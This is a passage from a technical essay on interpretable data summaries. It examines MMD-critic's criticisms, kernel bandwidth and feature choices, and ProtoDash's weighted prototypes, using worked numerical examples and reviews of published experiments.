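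The signed rule can never identify where the prototypes over-represent the data. It also gives odd results once the positive values run out. With prototypes 1 and 6, the highest value after point 12's is −0.013, at point 0, which is the best-represented point in the dataset.

### Keeping the criticisms apart

Similar points have similar witness values, so the points with the highest scores may all come from the same group. The basic score of a set of criticisms can't prevent this, because, as Ji Gao notes, it just adds up the scores of the individual points. MMD-critic therefore includes a second term that rewards variety. It looks for the set C of criticisms that maximises

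Σ |f(x)| + log det K,

where the sum runs over the criticisms and K is the table of similarities between them. The determinant, det K, is a single number calculated from the table. With a Gaussian kernel it is 1 if the criticisms have no similarity to one another and 0 if two of them are identical. Its logarithm is therefore 0 at best and falls without limit as two criticisms approach each other.

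For two criticisms with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². Two points at a distance of one bandwidth have a similarity of 0.607, so choosing both costs

−log(1 − 0.607²) = 0.459.

At two bandwidths the cost is only 0.018, and at half a bandwidth it is 1.51.

MMD-critic builds the set by greedy selection. At each step it adds the candidate u with the highest value of

|f(u)| + log(1 − r(u)).

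Here r(u) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the candidate's bump can be reproduced by a weighted sum of the existing criticisms' bumps. It is 0 for the first criticism, so that choice depends only on the witness function.

With 1 as the only prototype, the scores alone would rank the candidates in the order 0, 2, 6, 7, 12. The variety term doesn't change the first three, because 0 and 2 are two bandwidths apart and 6 is far from both. But 7 is next to 6, so the term lowers its value from 0.268 to −0.191, and the fourth criticism is 12, with a value of 0.167. Among the photographs, the same term rules out a second forest, so the second and third criticisms are a city and a desert.

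The combined objective is submodular, as Kim and colleagues say, but it is not monotone with a Gaussian kernel. Adding a criticism can lower the total, as adding 7 would have done. The 63% guarantee for greedy selection requires both properties, so it doesn't automatically hold for criticisms either.

### How the witness function came to criticize models

Lloyd and Ghahramani's experiments with fitted models show what kinds of error the witness function finds. They first fitted a normal curve to Newcomb's speed-of-light data, but two outliers stretched the curve, and it failed their test. When they fitted it again without the outliers, it passed with a p-value of about 0.5, even though it explained the outliers very poorly.

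The outliers had affected the first test by distorting the fit where most of the measurements lay. Once they no longer affected the fit, they were too few for the test to detect. Lloyd and Ghahramani conclude that a test with this kind of kernel finds "dense" discrepancies, and that it detects outliers only when the fitting method is not robust to them. They don't regard this as a failure, because a test designed to detect too many kinds of discrepancy would have little statistical power to detect any one of them with limited data.

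They saw a similar effect in a series of unemployment figures. Outliers recurred at certain times, so a regression method that assumed normally distributed errors overestimated the variability there. The witness function had peaks and troughs at those times.

In another experiment, Lloyd and Ghahramani generated artificial data with ten variables and five clusters, one of which had heavier tails than a normal distribution. They fitted a mixture of five normal distributions and reduced the data to two dimensions before comparing it with the model. They recommend reducing the dimensions when there are many variables, because density estimates become unreliable and the witness function hard to interpret. The witness function clearly picked out the poorly fitted cluster, and the test gave a p-value of 0.05. A mixture of ten normal distributions approximated the heavy tails well enough that the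 test no longer found a difference.

The experiments on handwritten digits are closer to what MMD-critic does, because Lloyd and Ghahramani summarized the witness function by showing images. They trained a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network that can generate new data, on the MNIST collection of digits. The 3,000 images it generated looked like digits, and any systematic flaws were hard to see. Lloyd and Ghahramani compared the generated images with the real ones separately for each digit, and every p-value was below 0.001.

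To check that the result did not depend on one network's random starting point, Lloyd and Ghahramani trained 1,500 networks from different starting points and took one image from each. The p-values were again all below 0.001. Isolated bad images hardly affect this test, so they concluded that the networks were making consistent mistakes, such as drawing a 0 when asked for a 7, or a 5 when asked for an 8.

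A deep belief network, which has more layers, did not confuse the digits in this way, apart from some very odd 1s. But many of its 2s, 3s, 7s and 8s looked "ghosted", with strokes that faded in and out. The digits that the network under-represented showed no ghosting.

The digit experiments used the opposite sign from MMD-critic's, so a peak marked something the model produced too often. These peaks were informative because a generative network can produce faulty images unlike any real digit, such as a ghosted 3. MMD-critic's prototypes are real data points, so there can be too many of them in some area, but they can't be faulty in this way. A negative criticism is therefore just another ordinary photograph of something the prototypes already show.

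Unlike Lloyd and Ghahramani's method, MMD-critic has no significance test, and it returns as many criticisms as the user requests. If the user asks for two criticisms of the prototypes 1 and 6, the second is 7, which the prototypes represent well.

### A lone point counts for little in a large dataset

Newcomb's outliers illustrate a general property of the witness function. The function's value is 1/n at a point that has no similarity to any prototype or other data point, because only the point's similarity to itself contributes. The value is about c/n at a point in a group of c very similar points that no prototype resembles. Among 10,000 points, the value is 0.0001 for an isolated point and about 0.02 for a member of an unrepresented group of 200.

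The point at 12 ranks first in the six-point dataset because n is so small that 1/n is 0.167. If each of the other five points occurred 1,000 times and 12 still occurred once, the value at 12 with the same two prototypes would be 0.0002, the smallest in magnitude. The value at 0 would be 0.045, more than 200 times as large, although 0 is only one bandwidth from a prototype.

The witness function is therefore much better for finding common things that the prototypes leave out than for finding a single strange record.

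### Outliers, rare subgroups, wrong labels and wrong predictions

People often describe criticisms as if they were some other kind of unusual point. The following table separates five kinds that can overlap.

| Kind of point | What makes it one |
|---|---|
| Criticism | The prototypes misstate the density around it |
| Outlier | It lies far from nearly all other points |
| Member of a rare subgroup | Few points in the dataset are of its kind |
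| Mislabelled point | Its recorded label is wrong |
| Misclassified example | The model predicts its label wrongly |

Unlike an outlier, a criticism depends on the choice of prototypes. If 12 becomes a prototype, it can no longer be a criticism, but it is still an outlier.

**Outliers.** Suppose a faulty camera gives 20 of 1,000 photographs the same purple tint. Each of the 20 is far from the other 980, so they are all outliers by the definition in the table. But each has 19 close neighbours, so a detector that flags points with fewer than five close neighbours would flag none of them. If no prototype is purple, the witness function is about 0.02 at each of the 20, compared with 0.001 at a photograph that resembles no other.

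Jitkrittum and Szabó both summarize criticisms as minorities, but a minority can produce a criticism only if it differs from the majority under the kernel. Suppose that 20 photographs of wolves are mixed with 500 of huskies, and that the two animals have almost the same embeddings. Husky prototypes then represent the wolves well under the kernel, and there is no reason to expect the witness function to be larger at a wolf than at a husky. A rare subgroup with distinct embeddings may also receive its own prototype, as the forests did, and the witness function can then be negative there.

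Whether a wrong label matters depends on the kernel. If a handwritten seven is labelled "one", the error has no effect under the global kernel, which doesn't use labels. The local kernel compares the image only with others labelled "one". If it resembles none of them, it counts as a lone point and scores 1/n, or 0.00014 for the 7,291 postal digits. Fifty similar sevens with the same wrong label would each score about 0.007, so repeated mistakes are much easier to find than single ones.

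*SAMOSA* (2025), which presents a method for choosing the data points that people should label next, equates criticisms with atypical samples. It suggests that seeing such samples might help people label data more accurately, but leaves this to future work and assumes perfect labels in its experiments.

**Misclassified examples.** The only model in MMD-critic is the set of prototypes, and the calculation uses no predictions. Several descriptions of the method can be confusing on this point. *SAMOSA* describes criticisms as samples that do not fit "the model" well, and another NIPS referee summarized the method as finding examples where a model performs badly.

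The six points show that the strongest criticism and a model's errors can be different points. Let 0 and 1 belong to class A and the other four points to class B, with 1 and 6 as the prototypes. A nearest-prototype classifier correctly puts 12, the strongest criticism, in class B because 6 is the more similar prototype. It wrongly puts 2 in class A, although the witness function at 2 is only −0.013. Someone who wants to see a model's errors has to select points by the model's predictions.

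### Is this just outlier detection?

One NIPS referee thought the part of MMD-critic that selects criticisms was an outlier selection algorithm, and objected that the paper neither discussed the connection nor compared the method with any existing outlier detector. The experiments compared it only with methods for choosing prototypes, which the referee called "straw-men".

Kim and colleagues' own descriptions partly support this reading. On a page that Jitkrittum reproduces, they say that the criticisms of the postal digits "clearly capture outliers", but they describe the ImageNet criticisms that show dogs in costumes as "unusual, but potentially frequent". The other ImageNet criticisms included a black-and-white photograph and pictures of dogs in motion. A dataset could easily contain hundreds of each, so these seem more like members of an unrepresented group than isolated points. *Understanding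 collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* also introduces criticisms as a response to outliers that a small summary explains badly.

The difference between 1/n and c/n answers the referee as far as the witness function is concerned. The function is a poor outlier detector because it gives a lone point almost no weight in a large dataset and gives larger groups more weight.

However, the complete algorithm also has the variety term, which can favour outliers. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 points, 20 of which form a group of similar points without a prototype. Each of the 20 has a witness value of 0.02, while a lone outlier has 0.001. If each point in the group has a similarity of just 0.2 to one earlier criticism, the variety term lowers its value by 0.041, to −0.021. The outlier resembles no other point, so its value stays at 0.001 and the algorithm chooses it.

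The objective has no parameter for balancing the two terms, and in a large dataset even a modest similarity can outweigh the witness function. This may be why so many of the digit criticisms looked like outliers, since images of the same digit usually share some pixels. Jitkrittum asks in his talk what would happen without the log-determinant term. Running the algorithm on the digits with and without it would show how much this term contributes to the resemblance to outlier detection.

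A different definition also doesn't show that criticisms are more useful than outliers. *MARGIN* (2017) compares two ways of choosing criticisms, but its test doesn't settle this question. The MARGIN method links each data point to its neighbours in a graph. It removes a point and its neighbours, then measures the MMD between the remaining data with and without that point. Points become prototypes in regions where these measurements agree closely and criticisms in regions where they disagree.

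The *MARGIN* experiment evaluated criticisms by training a classifier on them alone and measuring its error on new images. Higher error counted as better, because good criticisms are supposed to be unrepresentative. MARGIN's criticisms led to significantly higher errors than MMD-critic's. But outliers and mislabelled images would also make bad training data, so a method could do well on this test by selecting only those.

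The referee's request for a comparison therefore still stands. In their slides, Kim and colleagues list four families of outlier detectors as related work, including distance-based and clustering-based methods. They also list as future work an experiment with people that would compare criticisms with the output of outlier detectors.

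## How the number of examples, the kernel and the features change the selection

MMD-critic can make a data point a prototype, a criticism or neither, depending on the data, how many prototypes the user asks for, how wide the kernel is and which features describe each point.

### Adding a third prototype

With prototypes 1 and 6, the strongest criticism among the six points is 12, and the best-represented points are 0 and 2. If the user asks for a third prototype, greedy selection picks 12, and the strongest criticisms become 0 and 2, both at 0.088. These two points belong to the densest group, which holds half the data but gets only a third of the weight because it has one of three equally weighted prototypes.

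The table shows how the strongest criticism changes as greedy selection continues.

| Number of prototypes | Prototypes | Strongest criticism | Witness function there | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.316 | 0.538 |
| 2 | 1, 6 | 12 | 0.167 | 0.139 |
| 3 | 1, 6, 12 | 0 | 0.088 | 0.073 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 6, 12 | 7 | 0.116 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 0, 1, 6, 7, 12 | 2 | 0.142 | 0.028 |

The strongest criticism changes from each row to the next. For example, the point at 0 is the strongest criticism in the first and third rows, one of the two best-represented points in the second, and a prototype in the fourth.

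### Is the distinction arbitrary?

Gao calls this sensitivity the method's crucial limitation, because there is no simple general way to decide how many prototypes and criticisms to show. Whether 12 looks typical or exceptional depends on how many the user chose to show, and that choice may be arbitrary.

One reply is that the table contains no contradiction, because a criticism only describes a point's relation to a set of prototypes. The prototypes 1 and 6 represent the point at 0 well, while the prototypes 1, 6 and 12 give its surroundings too little weight. This reply works if people see the criticisms next to the prototypes. It does not justify saying that a certain loan applicant "is a criticism", or comparing the criticisms of two datasets when the numbers of prototypes differ.

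Another reply is to choose the number from the data, by plotting MMD² against the number of prototypes and stopping where the curve flattens. In the table, each drop in MMD² is smaller than the last up to the fourth prototype. One might reasonably stop at two prototypes or at three, and that choice decides whether 12 is a criticism or a prototype.

The curve can also flatten for reasons that have nothing to do with the data. If no two points have any similarity, then for m prototypes chosen from n points

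MMD² = 1/m − 1/n.

For six points this gives 0.833, 0.333, 0.167, 0.083, 0.033 and 0. This curve also bends, although it doesn't depend on which prototypes are chosen. In practice, the time people have to look at examples may be a better basis for deciding how many to select than the shape of the curve.

### Very narrow and very wide kernels

The bandwidth can matter as much as the number of prototypes. With a very narrow kernel, every point is similar only to itself, so every non-prototype has the same witness value, 1/n. All the candidates for criticisms then tie, and something irrelevant, such as the order of the rows in a file, determines which are chosen.

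To meet the condition behind the 63% guarantee for greedy selection, the user has to move towards this limit. For the six points, the condition requires a bandwidth below 0.30. At that bandwidth, with prototypes 1 and 6, the witness values of the other four points all lie between 0.165 and 0.167. The documentation for Xplique's *MMDCritic*, an implementation for neural networks, recommends the Gaussian kernel on the grounds that it meets the condition, but a Gaussian kernel does so only when it is this narrow.

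With a very wide kernel, all points look alike. At a bandwidth of 100, every similarity among the six points is above 0.99. Each point is therefore about as similar to the prototypes as to the data, so every witness value is close to 0.

The choice is less arbitrary here than with a narrow kernel, but it follows a crude rule. For a very wide Gaussian kernel,

MMD² ≈ (mean of the data − mean of the prototypes)² / σ²,

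so the algorithm does little more than match averages. The mean of the six points is 4.67. Greedy selection first takes 6, the point nearest to it, and then 2, which brings the prototypes' mean to 4. The strongest criticism is 0, with a witness value of −0.0009. The isolated point at 12 has the smallest value of the four candidates.

The variety term then determines the choice. Adding 12 as the second criticism lowers that term by 4.2 and adding 1 lowers it by 9.2, while no witness value reaches 0.001. The second criticism is 12 only because it is the candidate least similar to 0.

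Users can spot both problems by looking at the similarities between pairs of different points. If nearly all are close to 0, the kernel is too narrow, and if nearly all are close to 1, it is too wide.

### Three ways to set the bandwidth

If the data have labels, the user can try several bandwidths and keep the one whose prototypes best classify held-out points. Seldon's *ProtoSelect on Adult Census and CIFAR10* uses a validation set in this way to choose the radius for Bien and Tibshirani's method. It notes that a Gaussian kernel would require searching for the radius and the kernel's parameters together. MMD-critic's code also uses a bandwidth chosen by cross-validation for the postal digits.

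This approach assumes that prototypes that classify well also summarize well, and labels may not be enough to choose a bandwidth. Suppose 0, 1 and 2 are in class A and the other three points are in class B. With two prototypes, a bandwidth of 1 gives 1 and 6, and a bandwidth of 5 gives 2 and 7. Both pairs classify all six points correctly.

Lloyd and Ghahramani chose the kernel bandwidth by predictive likelihood, which requires no labels. They treated a point's average similarity to the data as an estimate of the data's density at that point. For each bandwidth, they built the estimate from four fifths of the data and checked how probable it made the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth. They kept the bandwidth that best predicted the held-out data. The method assumes that the best bandwidth for predicting new data is also the best for comparing examples.

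In a small dataset, a single outlier can dominate the choice of bandwidth. Predicting each of the six points from the other five gives a best bandwidth of about 4.5. A narrower kernel would give the point at 12 almost no probability, since its nearest neighbour is five units away. Without that point, the best bandwidth is just over 1.

The quickest rule sets the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of points. It is the default in *regMMD* (2025), a software package for fitting statistical models with MMD. The rule relies on the distance between two arbitrary points being a good scale for judging similarity. In clustered data, however, most pairs contain points from different clusters, so the median tends to measure the gaps between clusters. Among the six points, only 4 of the 15 pairs lie within a group, and the median distance is 5.

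At that bandwidth, the prototypes are 2 and 7, and the first criticism is 6, which is right next to the prototype 7. The second criticism is 12. Its witness value is only 0.025, the third largest of the four in magnitude, but it is selected because of the variety term.

The same median can give different bandwidths, depending on how the kernel is written. The kernel in *regMMD* leaves out the factor of 2 in the Gaussian formula, so a median of 5 corresponds to a σ of about 3.5. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) instead sets σ² to the mean squared distance, which would give a σ of 6.4 for the six points. It then adds several Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths so that MMD can detect differences at several scales. This makes the result depend less on any one bandwidth, though the user still has to choose the range.

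Evidence on the median rule comes mostly from statistical tests. Researchers can measure a test's power, which is the share of trials in which it detects a real difference. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) compared pairs of two-dimensional normal distributions using samples of 150 points. MMD's power fell from 0.900 at 0.3 times the median bandwidth to 0.330 at the median and 0.037 at twice the median.

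The median did much better in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024), where its power was broadly similar to that of the best fixed bandwidth and sometimes higher. Bandwidths of 0.1 and 10 did noticeably worse. A bandwidth that works for one dataset may therefore fail for another, and *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) advises choosing it carefully each time. None of these experiments tested whether the bandwidth led to useful examples.

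### Features decide what counts as similar

A kernel can compare only what the features record. With raw pixels, a black-and-white photograph of a spaniel may be far from a colour photograph of the same dog. With embeddings from a neural network, such as the lists of 2,048 numbers that Kim and colleagues used for ImageNet, the distance depends on what the network learned to distinguish, so the selection depends partly on the network.

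Kim and colleagues left the effect of the kernel to future work, and Jitkrittum lists the effect of the embeddings among the open questions about the paper. The survey *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) finds that distance-based selection methods rely heavily on the quality of the embeddings. It describes a shift from networks trained to recognize a fixed set of labels to general-purpose models, whose embeddings transfer better to new kinds of images.

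*Diversity Without Labels* (2026) looked for image features in which the measured quality of a selected subset best predicts the performance of a model trained on it. Over 5,265 runs on five datasets and three kinds of task, the correlation between the two was 0.357, so measured quality accounts for only about 13% of the variation in performance. A subset can therefore score well in the chosen features and still be a poor one to train on.

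Tables have a different problem, because their columns may have different units and some may be irrelevant. If a bank records income in dollars and age in years, a $1,000 difference in income outweighs any difference in age. The usual remedy is to divide each column by its standard deviation, but this gives an irrelevant column as much influence as a relevant one.

Suppose two customers are identical in every relevant column, but the table also has irrelevant columns with independent, normally distributed values. With standardized columns and a bandwidth of 1, each irrelevant column multiplies the customers' average similarity by 1/√3, or 0.577. Ten such columns reduce it from 1 to 0.004. The kernel is then effectively too narrow, even though its bandwidth hasn't changed. A wider kernel would raise the similarity again, but it would also make the kernel less sensitive to relevant differences.

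*Alike Parts* (2026) uses estimates of each feature's importance to select prototypes. It also penalizes prototypes that rely on the same features as earlier ones, so that the selection covers more features. One of its settings worked best on every dataset, but another needed tuning for each.

TensorFlow's *Proximities and Prototypes with Random Forests* measures similarity with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Two rows are similar if many of the trees sort them into the same final group. Columns that no tree uses don't affect the similarity, and neither do the units of measurement. This similarity is a valid kernel, so it could replace the Gaussian kernel in MMD-critic. But the forest needs labels for training, and the selected examples then partly describe the forest as well as the data.

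### Too many dimensions

A large number of features causes problems even if all of them are relevant. Two random points with 100 independent, standardized, normally distributed features have a squared distance of 200 on average, with a standard deviation of only 28. If the bandwidth is set to the typical distance between points, most pairs have a similarity between about 0.57 and 0.65. Hardly any point has close neighbours, so the average similarity to the data is a poor indicator of where the data are dense, and the witness function becomes unreliable as well.

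Real data are usually less extreme, because their features are correlated. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, for example, so photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Lloyd and Ghahramani exploited such correlations when they reduced their data to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most.

Dropping directions with little variation may discard information that matters. In photographs of skin, lighting could account for most of the variation, while a small lesion changes only a few pixels. Reducing the photographs to two components might then preserve the lighting but remove the lesion, and no choice of bandwidth could recover it.

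### How much do selected examples change?

In *Prototype Selection Using Topological Data Analysis*, Eckert, Ceyhan and Schenck (2025) measured the stability of eight selection methods on 15 datasets. They ran each method ten times per dataset, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time. They compared the selections using Jaccard similarity, the number of points in both selections divided by the number in at least one.

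The averages ranged from 0.057 to 0.225, and one of the paper's own methods had the highest. The comparison did not include MMD-critic, but SPOTGreedy, which also builds its set greedily to match the distribution of the data, scored 0.076. At that level, two sets of 50 prototypes would share only about seven points, even though any two runs used mostly the same data. This is roughly twice the overlap expected from random selections of the same size.

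Some of the instability came from the settings, because Eckert and colleagues retuned each method in every run. Despite the instability, classifiers trained on SPOTGreedy's prototypes were among the most accurate in the comparison, so quite different sets can represent the same data about equally well. Jaccard similarity counts only identical points, so replacing 6 with 7 counts as a complete change.

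Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, instead measured how far prototypes move. They studied networks that learn their own prototypes, so their results apply to MMD-critic only indirectly. Their scores equal 1 when the prototypes stay the same and fall towards 0 as the average distance moved grows.

On a dataset of heartbeat recordings, retraining the networks under the same conditions gave consistency scores between 0.28 and 0.60. Adding a little noise to the recordings hardly changed which prototypes were nearest, with scores between 0.83 and 1.00. Someone who runs MMD-critic on embeddings should therefore also try embeddings from a retrained network, if one is available.

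### A check for users

A user can repeat the selection with a few more or fewer prototypes, a narrower or wider kernel, other reasonable features, or part of the data left out. The examples that keep appearing are the safest to rely on. Close neighbours should count as the same example.

The table shows eight selections from the six points, one for each combination of prototype count (two or three) and bandwidth (0.5, 1, 2 or 5). Each selection includes one criticism.

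| Point | Times a prototype | Times the first criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 | 4 |

Every selection includes at least one prototype from the group at 0, 1 and 2 and exactly one from the pair at 6 and 7, although no single point is a prototype every time. The point at 12 appears in seven of the eight selections, three times as a prototype and four times as a criticism. The user can be fairly confident that 12 belongs in the summary, but should also report that whether it is a prototype or a criticism depends on the settings.

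## Prototypes with weights, and other ways to match the data

MMD-critic gives every prototype the same weight, so it needs ten prototypes to match the dataset of 90 beach photographs and 10 forest photographs. If prototypes could have different weights, one beach photograph weighted 0.9 and one forest photograph weighted 0.1 would be enough.

The summary of the six points has the same problem. The prototypes 1, 6 and 12 stand for groups of three, two and one points, but each counts for a third of the summary, so the isolated point at 12 has twice the influence it should. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2017) presents ProtoDash, a method that lets the weights differ.

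### How ProtoDash chooses and weights its points

With a weight wⱼ for each prototype pⱼ, the distance becomes

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − 2 Σ wⱼ μⱼ + Σ wᵢ wⱼ k(pᵢ, pⱼ),

where μⱼ is the prototype's mean similarity to the data. Setting every weight to 1/m, for m prototypes, gives MMD-critic's formula again. ProtoDash doesn't allow negative weights, because a prototype that counted against the summary would confuse people.

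ProtoDash starts with no prototypes and repeats two steps. It first calculates

gⱼ = μⱼ − Σ wᵢ k(xⱼ, pᵢ)

for every point xⱼ that is not yet a prototype, and adds the point with the highest value. It then refits all the weights to make MMD² as small as possible. The refitting is a quadratic programme, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

The gradient gⱼ measures how quickly the fit starts to improve as the weight of xⱼ rises from zero. It is the witness function with a weighted sum of similarities to the prototypes in place of the average. ProtoDash therefore always picks the point whose surroundings the current prototypes under-represent the most.

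Here are the gradients for the six points, with each choice in bold.

| Point | At the start | After 1 | After 1 and 6 | After 1, 6 and 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.290 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 1 | **0.369** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 6 | 0.268 | **0.268** | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.105 | **0.105** |
| 12 | 0.167 | 0.167 | **0.167** | 0 |

The first weight is easy to find by hand. With 1 as the only prototype and w as its weight, MMD² is 0.275 − 2w(0.369) + w². This is lowest at w = 0.369, the prototype's mean similarity to the data. The next two prototypes have almost no similarity to the earlier ones, so their weights also equal their mean similarities.

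| Prototypes | Weights | MMD² | MMD² with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.369 | 0.139 | 0.538 |
| 1, 6 | 0.369, 0.268 | 0.068 | 0.139 |
| 1, 6, 12 | 0.369, 0.268, 0.167 | 0.040 | 0.073 |
| 1, 6, 12, 7 | 0.369, 0.167, 0.167, 0.167 | 0.022 | 0.066 |

The last row shows why refitting matters. Adding 7 as a prototype lowers the weight of 6 from 0.268 to 0.167, because 7 now represents part of the pair that 6 previously represented alone.

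These weights can differ from the groups' shares of the data. The group of three has half the data, but its prototype has a weight of only 0.369 because the other two points, 0 and 2, are only partly similar to it. The isolated point's weight of 0.167 equals its share. A prototype's weight is therefore lower than its group's share when the group's members differ from one another, and it also depends on the bandwidth.

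The three weights also add up to 0.80 rather than 1. If they had to add up to 1, the best values would be 0.434, 0.333 and 0.232, with an MMD² of 0.053. So about three fifths of the improvement from 0.073 to 0.040 comes from letting the weights differ, and the rest from letting their total fall below 1. Gurumoorthy and colleagues suggest requiring a total of 1 as a possible extension.

ProtoGreedy, a slower method from the same paper, compares candidates by how much each lowers MMD² once all the weights are refitted, whereas ProtoDash compares them by gradient. For example, if 7 joins 1, 6 and 12 and the other weights stay fixed, MMD² can fall by at most 0.011, the square of the gradient. Refitting all the weights lowers it by 0.018. Because ProtoGreedy refits the weights for every candidate, it solves nearly 49,000 quadratic programmes to choose 50 prototypes from 1,000 points, while ProtoDash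 solves 50. The two methods make the same first four choices on the six points, and Gurumoorthy and colleagues found their results practically indistinguishable in larger experiments.

### A guarantee without a condition on the kernel

The usual 63% guarantee for greedy selection fails for MMD-critic partly because a new prototype can make the summary worse. Each new prototype must take an equal share of the total weight, even if it adds nothing. ProtoDash can give a useless point a weight of zero, so the best achievable fit never gets worse. This is true for any symmetric positive definite kernel, so the similarities no longer have to be tiny. For example, adding 7 to the prototypes 1 and 6 raises MMD² under equal weights but lowers it from 0.068 to 0.050 under free weights.

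However, free weights do not make the objective submodular. If 1 is the only prototype, adding either 0 or 2 lowers MMD² by 0.007, but adding both lowers it by 0.022. Under submodularity, the joint gain could not exceed the sum of the separate gains, 0.014. Adding only one of the points pulls the summary to one side of the group, while adding both keeps it centred.

Gurumoorthy and colleagues therefore use a weaker property. The submodularity ratio is the sum of the separate gains divided by the joint gain:

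γ = Σ [f(L with i) − f(L)] / [f(L with S) − f(L)],

where L is the current set, S is a set of possible additions, i runs over S and f is the score. In the example the ratio is 0.014/0.022, or 0.63. A submodular objective always has a ratio of at least 1. An objective is weakly submodular if its ratio can fall below 1 but never below some fixed positive number.

If γ is the lowest ratio that can occur, ProtoGreedy achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible score. A ratio of 1 gives the usual 63%, and a ratio of 0.63 would give 47%. ProtoDash has a separate guarantee,

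1 − exp(−c/C),

where C is 1 for a Gaussian kernel. The number c depends on how distinct the points are. For m prototypes, it is at least the smallest eigenvalue of any table of similarities between 2m points, and that eigenvalue is close to 0 when two of the points are nearly identical.

For three prototypes from the six points, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.207, so the guarantee is only about 19%. ProtoDash does much better here, because the points it picks, 1, 6 and 12, are the best three. In a dataset where two points are a tenth of a bandwidth apart, the eigenvalue is at most 0.005 and the guarantee is at most 0.5%. Most large datasets contain pairs this close. Free weights remove the condition on the kernel, but the resulting guarantee may be too weak to be useful.

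### Are low-weight prototypes criticisms?

ProtoDash has no separate algorithm for criticisms. Gurumoorthy and colleagues say that its weights provide a single framework for finding both prototypes and criticisms, but they define criticisms in different ways. The abstract of a 2017 version of their paper defines them as the "lowest weighted prototypes". The final version describes them as the examples "farthest (or least weighted)" from the prototypes, and its abstract equates them with outliers.

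These definitions can pick out different points. With 1 and 6 as the prototypes, 6 has the lowest weight, although it represents the pair at 6 and 7 well, and 12 is the point farthest from the prototypes. If 12 is added as a third prototype, it has the lowest weight, but it is no longer far from the prototypes because it is one of them.

A low weight can also mean that a prototype has a close neighbour among the other prototypes. After the fourth choice, 6, 7 and 12 all have weights of about 0.167, although 12 is isolated and 6 and 7 are close together. If all six points become prototypes, every weight is one sixth.

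A low-weight prototype is not a criticism in the sense used by MMD-critic either. Once the weights are optimal, the gradient is zero at every prototype with a positive weight, as the gradient table shows. Gurumoorthy and colleagues use this fact in their proofs. The summary therefore matches the data's density exactly at those points, whereas a criticism marks a place where it doesn't.

The weights still help show rare cases. A viewer who sees a weight of 0.167 beside 12 can tell that few points resemble it, so the user can present 12 as an exception without having to stop at two prototypes.

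A user can find criticisms by looking for the largest gradients among the remaining points. For the prototypes 1, 6 and 12, the strongest criticism is 7, at 0.105. Under equal weights, 0 and 2 tied for the strongest.

### Customers, digits and questionnaires

ProtoDash can choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. Most of its experiments do this, so they test data selection more than explanation.

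The first experiment used two years of records from an online retailer with about 80 million customers, of whom about 2 million belonged to its loyalty scheme. Gurumoorthy and colleagues wanted to predict the 2015 spending of 9,878 customers who joined the scheme in 2016. They trained a model on the 2016 records of all the loyalty customers and about 1.5 million regular customers, whom ProtoDash chose to resemble the loyalty group.

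The model made significantly smaller errors with this selection than with those of MMD-critic, k-medoids or random choice, and it also did better than a model trained on everyone. But MMD-critic had chosen customers to represent the regular group, which is a different problem. In an earlier version of the paper, Gurumoorthy and colleagues adapted MMD-critic to match the loyalty group as well. This improved its results, but ProtoDash's error was still less than half as large.

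Nobody could look through 1.5 million prototypes, so this result is little evidence of how useful they are for explanation. The retailer's experts also checked the 100 prototypes with the highest weights and confirmed that 83 of these customers joined the loyalty scheme in 2017. Random selection would find far fewer, since only about one regular customer in 8,000 was known to have joined the year before.

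A fairer comparison would be with a simple list of the customers who visit and spend the most. Such a list might have included many of the same people, because the prototypes' weighted average number of visits was in the top 1% for regular customers and their average spending was in the top 2%. Gurumoorthy and colleagues don't report this comparison.

In the second experiment, the methods chose 200 prototypes from 1,500 handwritten digits in the MNIST collection. The target was a separate set of 5,420 digits, either balanced or skewed so that one digit made up 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or all of it. A nearest-prototype classifier then labelled the target images, using the weights only to decide which prototypes to keep.

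ProtoDash was slightly less accurate than k-medoids when there was little skew, but it became much more accurate as the skew increased. When every target image showed the same digit, ProtoDash chose almost only images of that digit. This makes classification easy, since a classifier whose prototypes are all sevens will label every image a seven. The standard versions of MMD-critic and k-medoids could not adapt this way because they did not use the target set. ProtoDash also outperformed the adapted version of MMD-critic.

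Gurumoorthy and colleagues came closer to testing explanations when they compared prototypes of single digits, though they relied on their own judgments of a few images. They thought ProtoDash's top three eights looked better than MMD-critic's, two of which had broken curves. They also compared criticisms, using the definition based on distance, and preferred ProtoDash's because its zeros looked "much worse".

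The third experiment used 40 health questionnaires from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, answered by the same 5,924 people. A public health expert wanted to know which questionnaires mattered most, so that people might have fewer to fill in. The researchers chose ten people as prototypes for each questionnaire and measured how well those ten represented the answers to each of the other questionnaires. A questionnaire ranked highly if its prototypes represented the others well on average.

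The expert separately listed the ten questionnaires he considered most important. The top tens from ProtoDash and ProtoGreedy overlapped more with his list than the other methods' top tens did. Two lists of ten chosen at random from the 40 questionnaires would share 2.5 on average. The result shows agreement with one expert about which questionnaires matter most, and he did not have to learn anything from the ten people chosen as prototypes.

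Gurumoorthy and colleagues also found that the prototypes from the early childhood questionnaire represented the income questionnaire best. They take this to mean that early childhood "most affects" income, and cite a study of social mobility in support. But the method only measures how well a selection of people matches a set of answers, and a good match could arise without any causal effect.

*An In-Depth Analysis of Data Reduction Methods for Sustainable Deep Learning* (2024) uses ProtoDash purely to reduce the amount of training data, applying it to each class separately and keeping only the selected examples.

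### Moving mass instead of comparing densities

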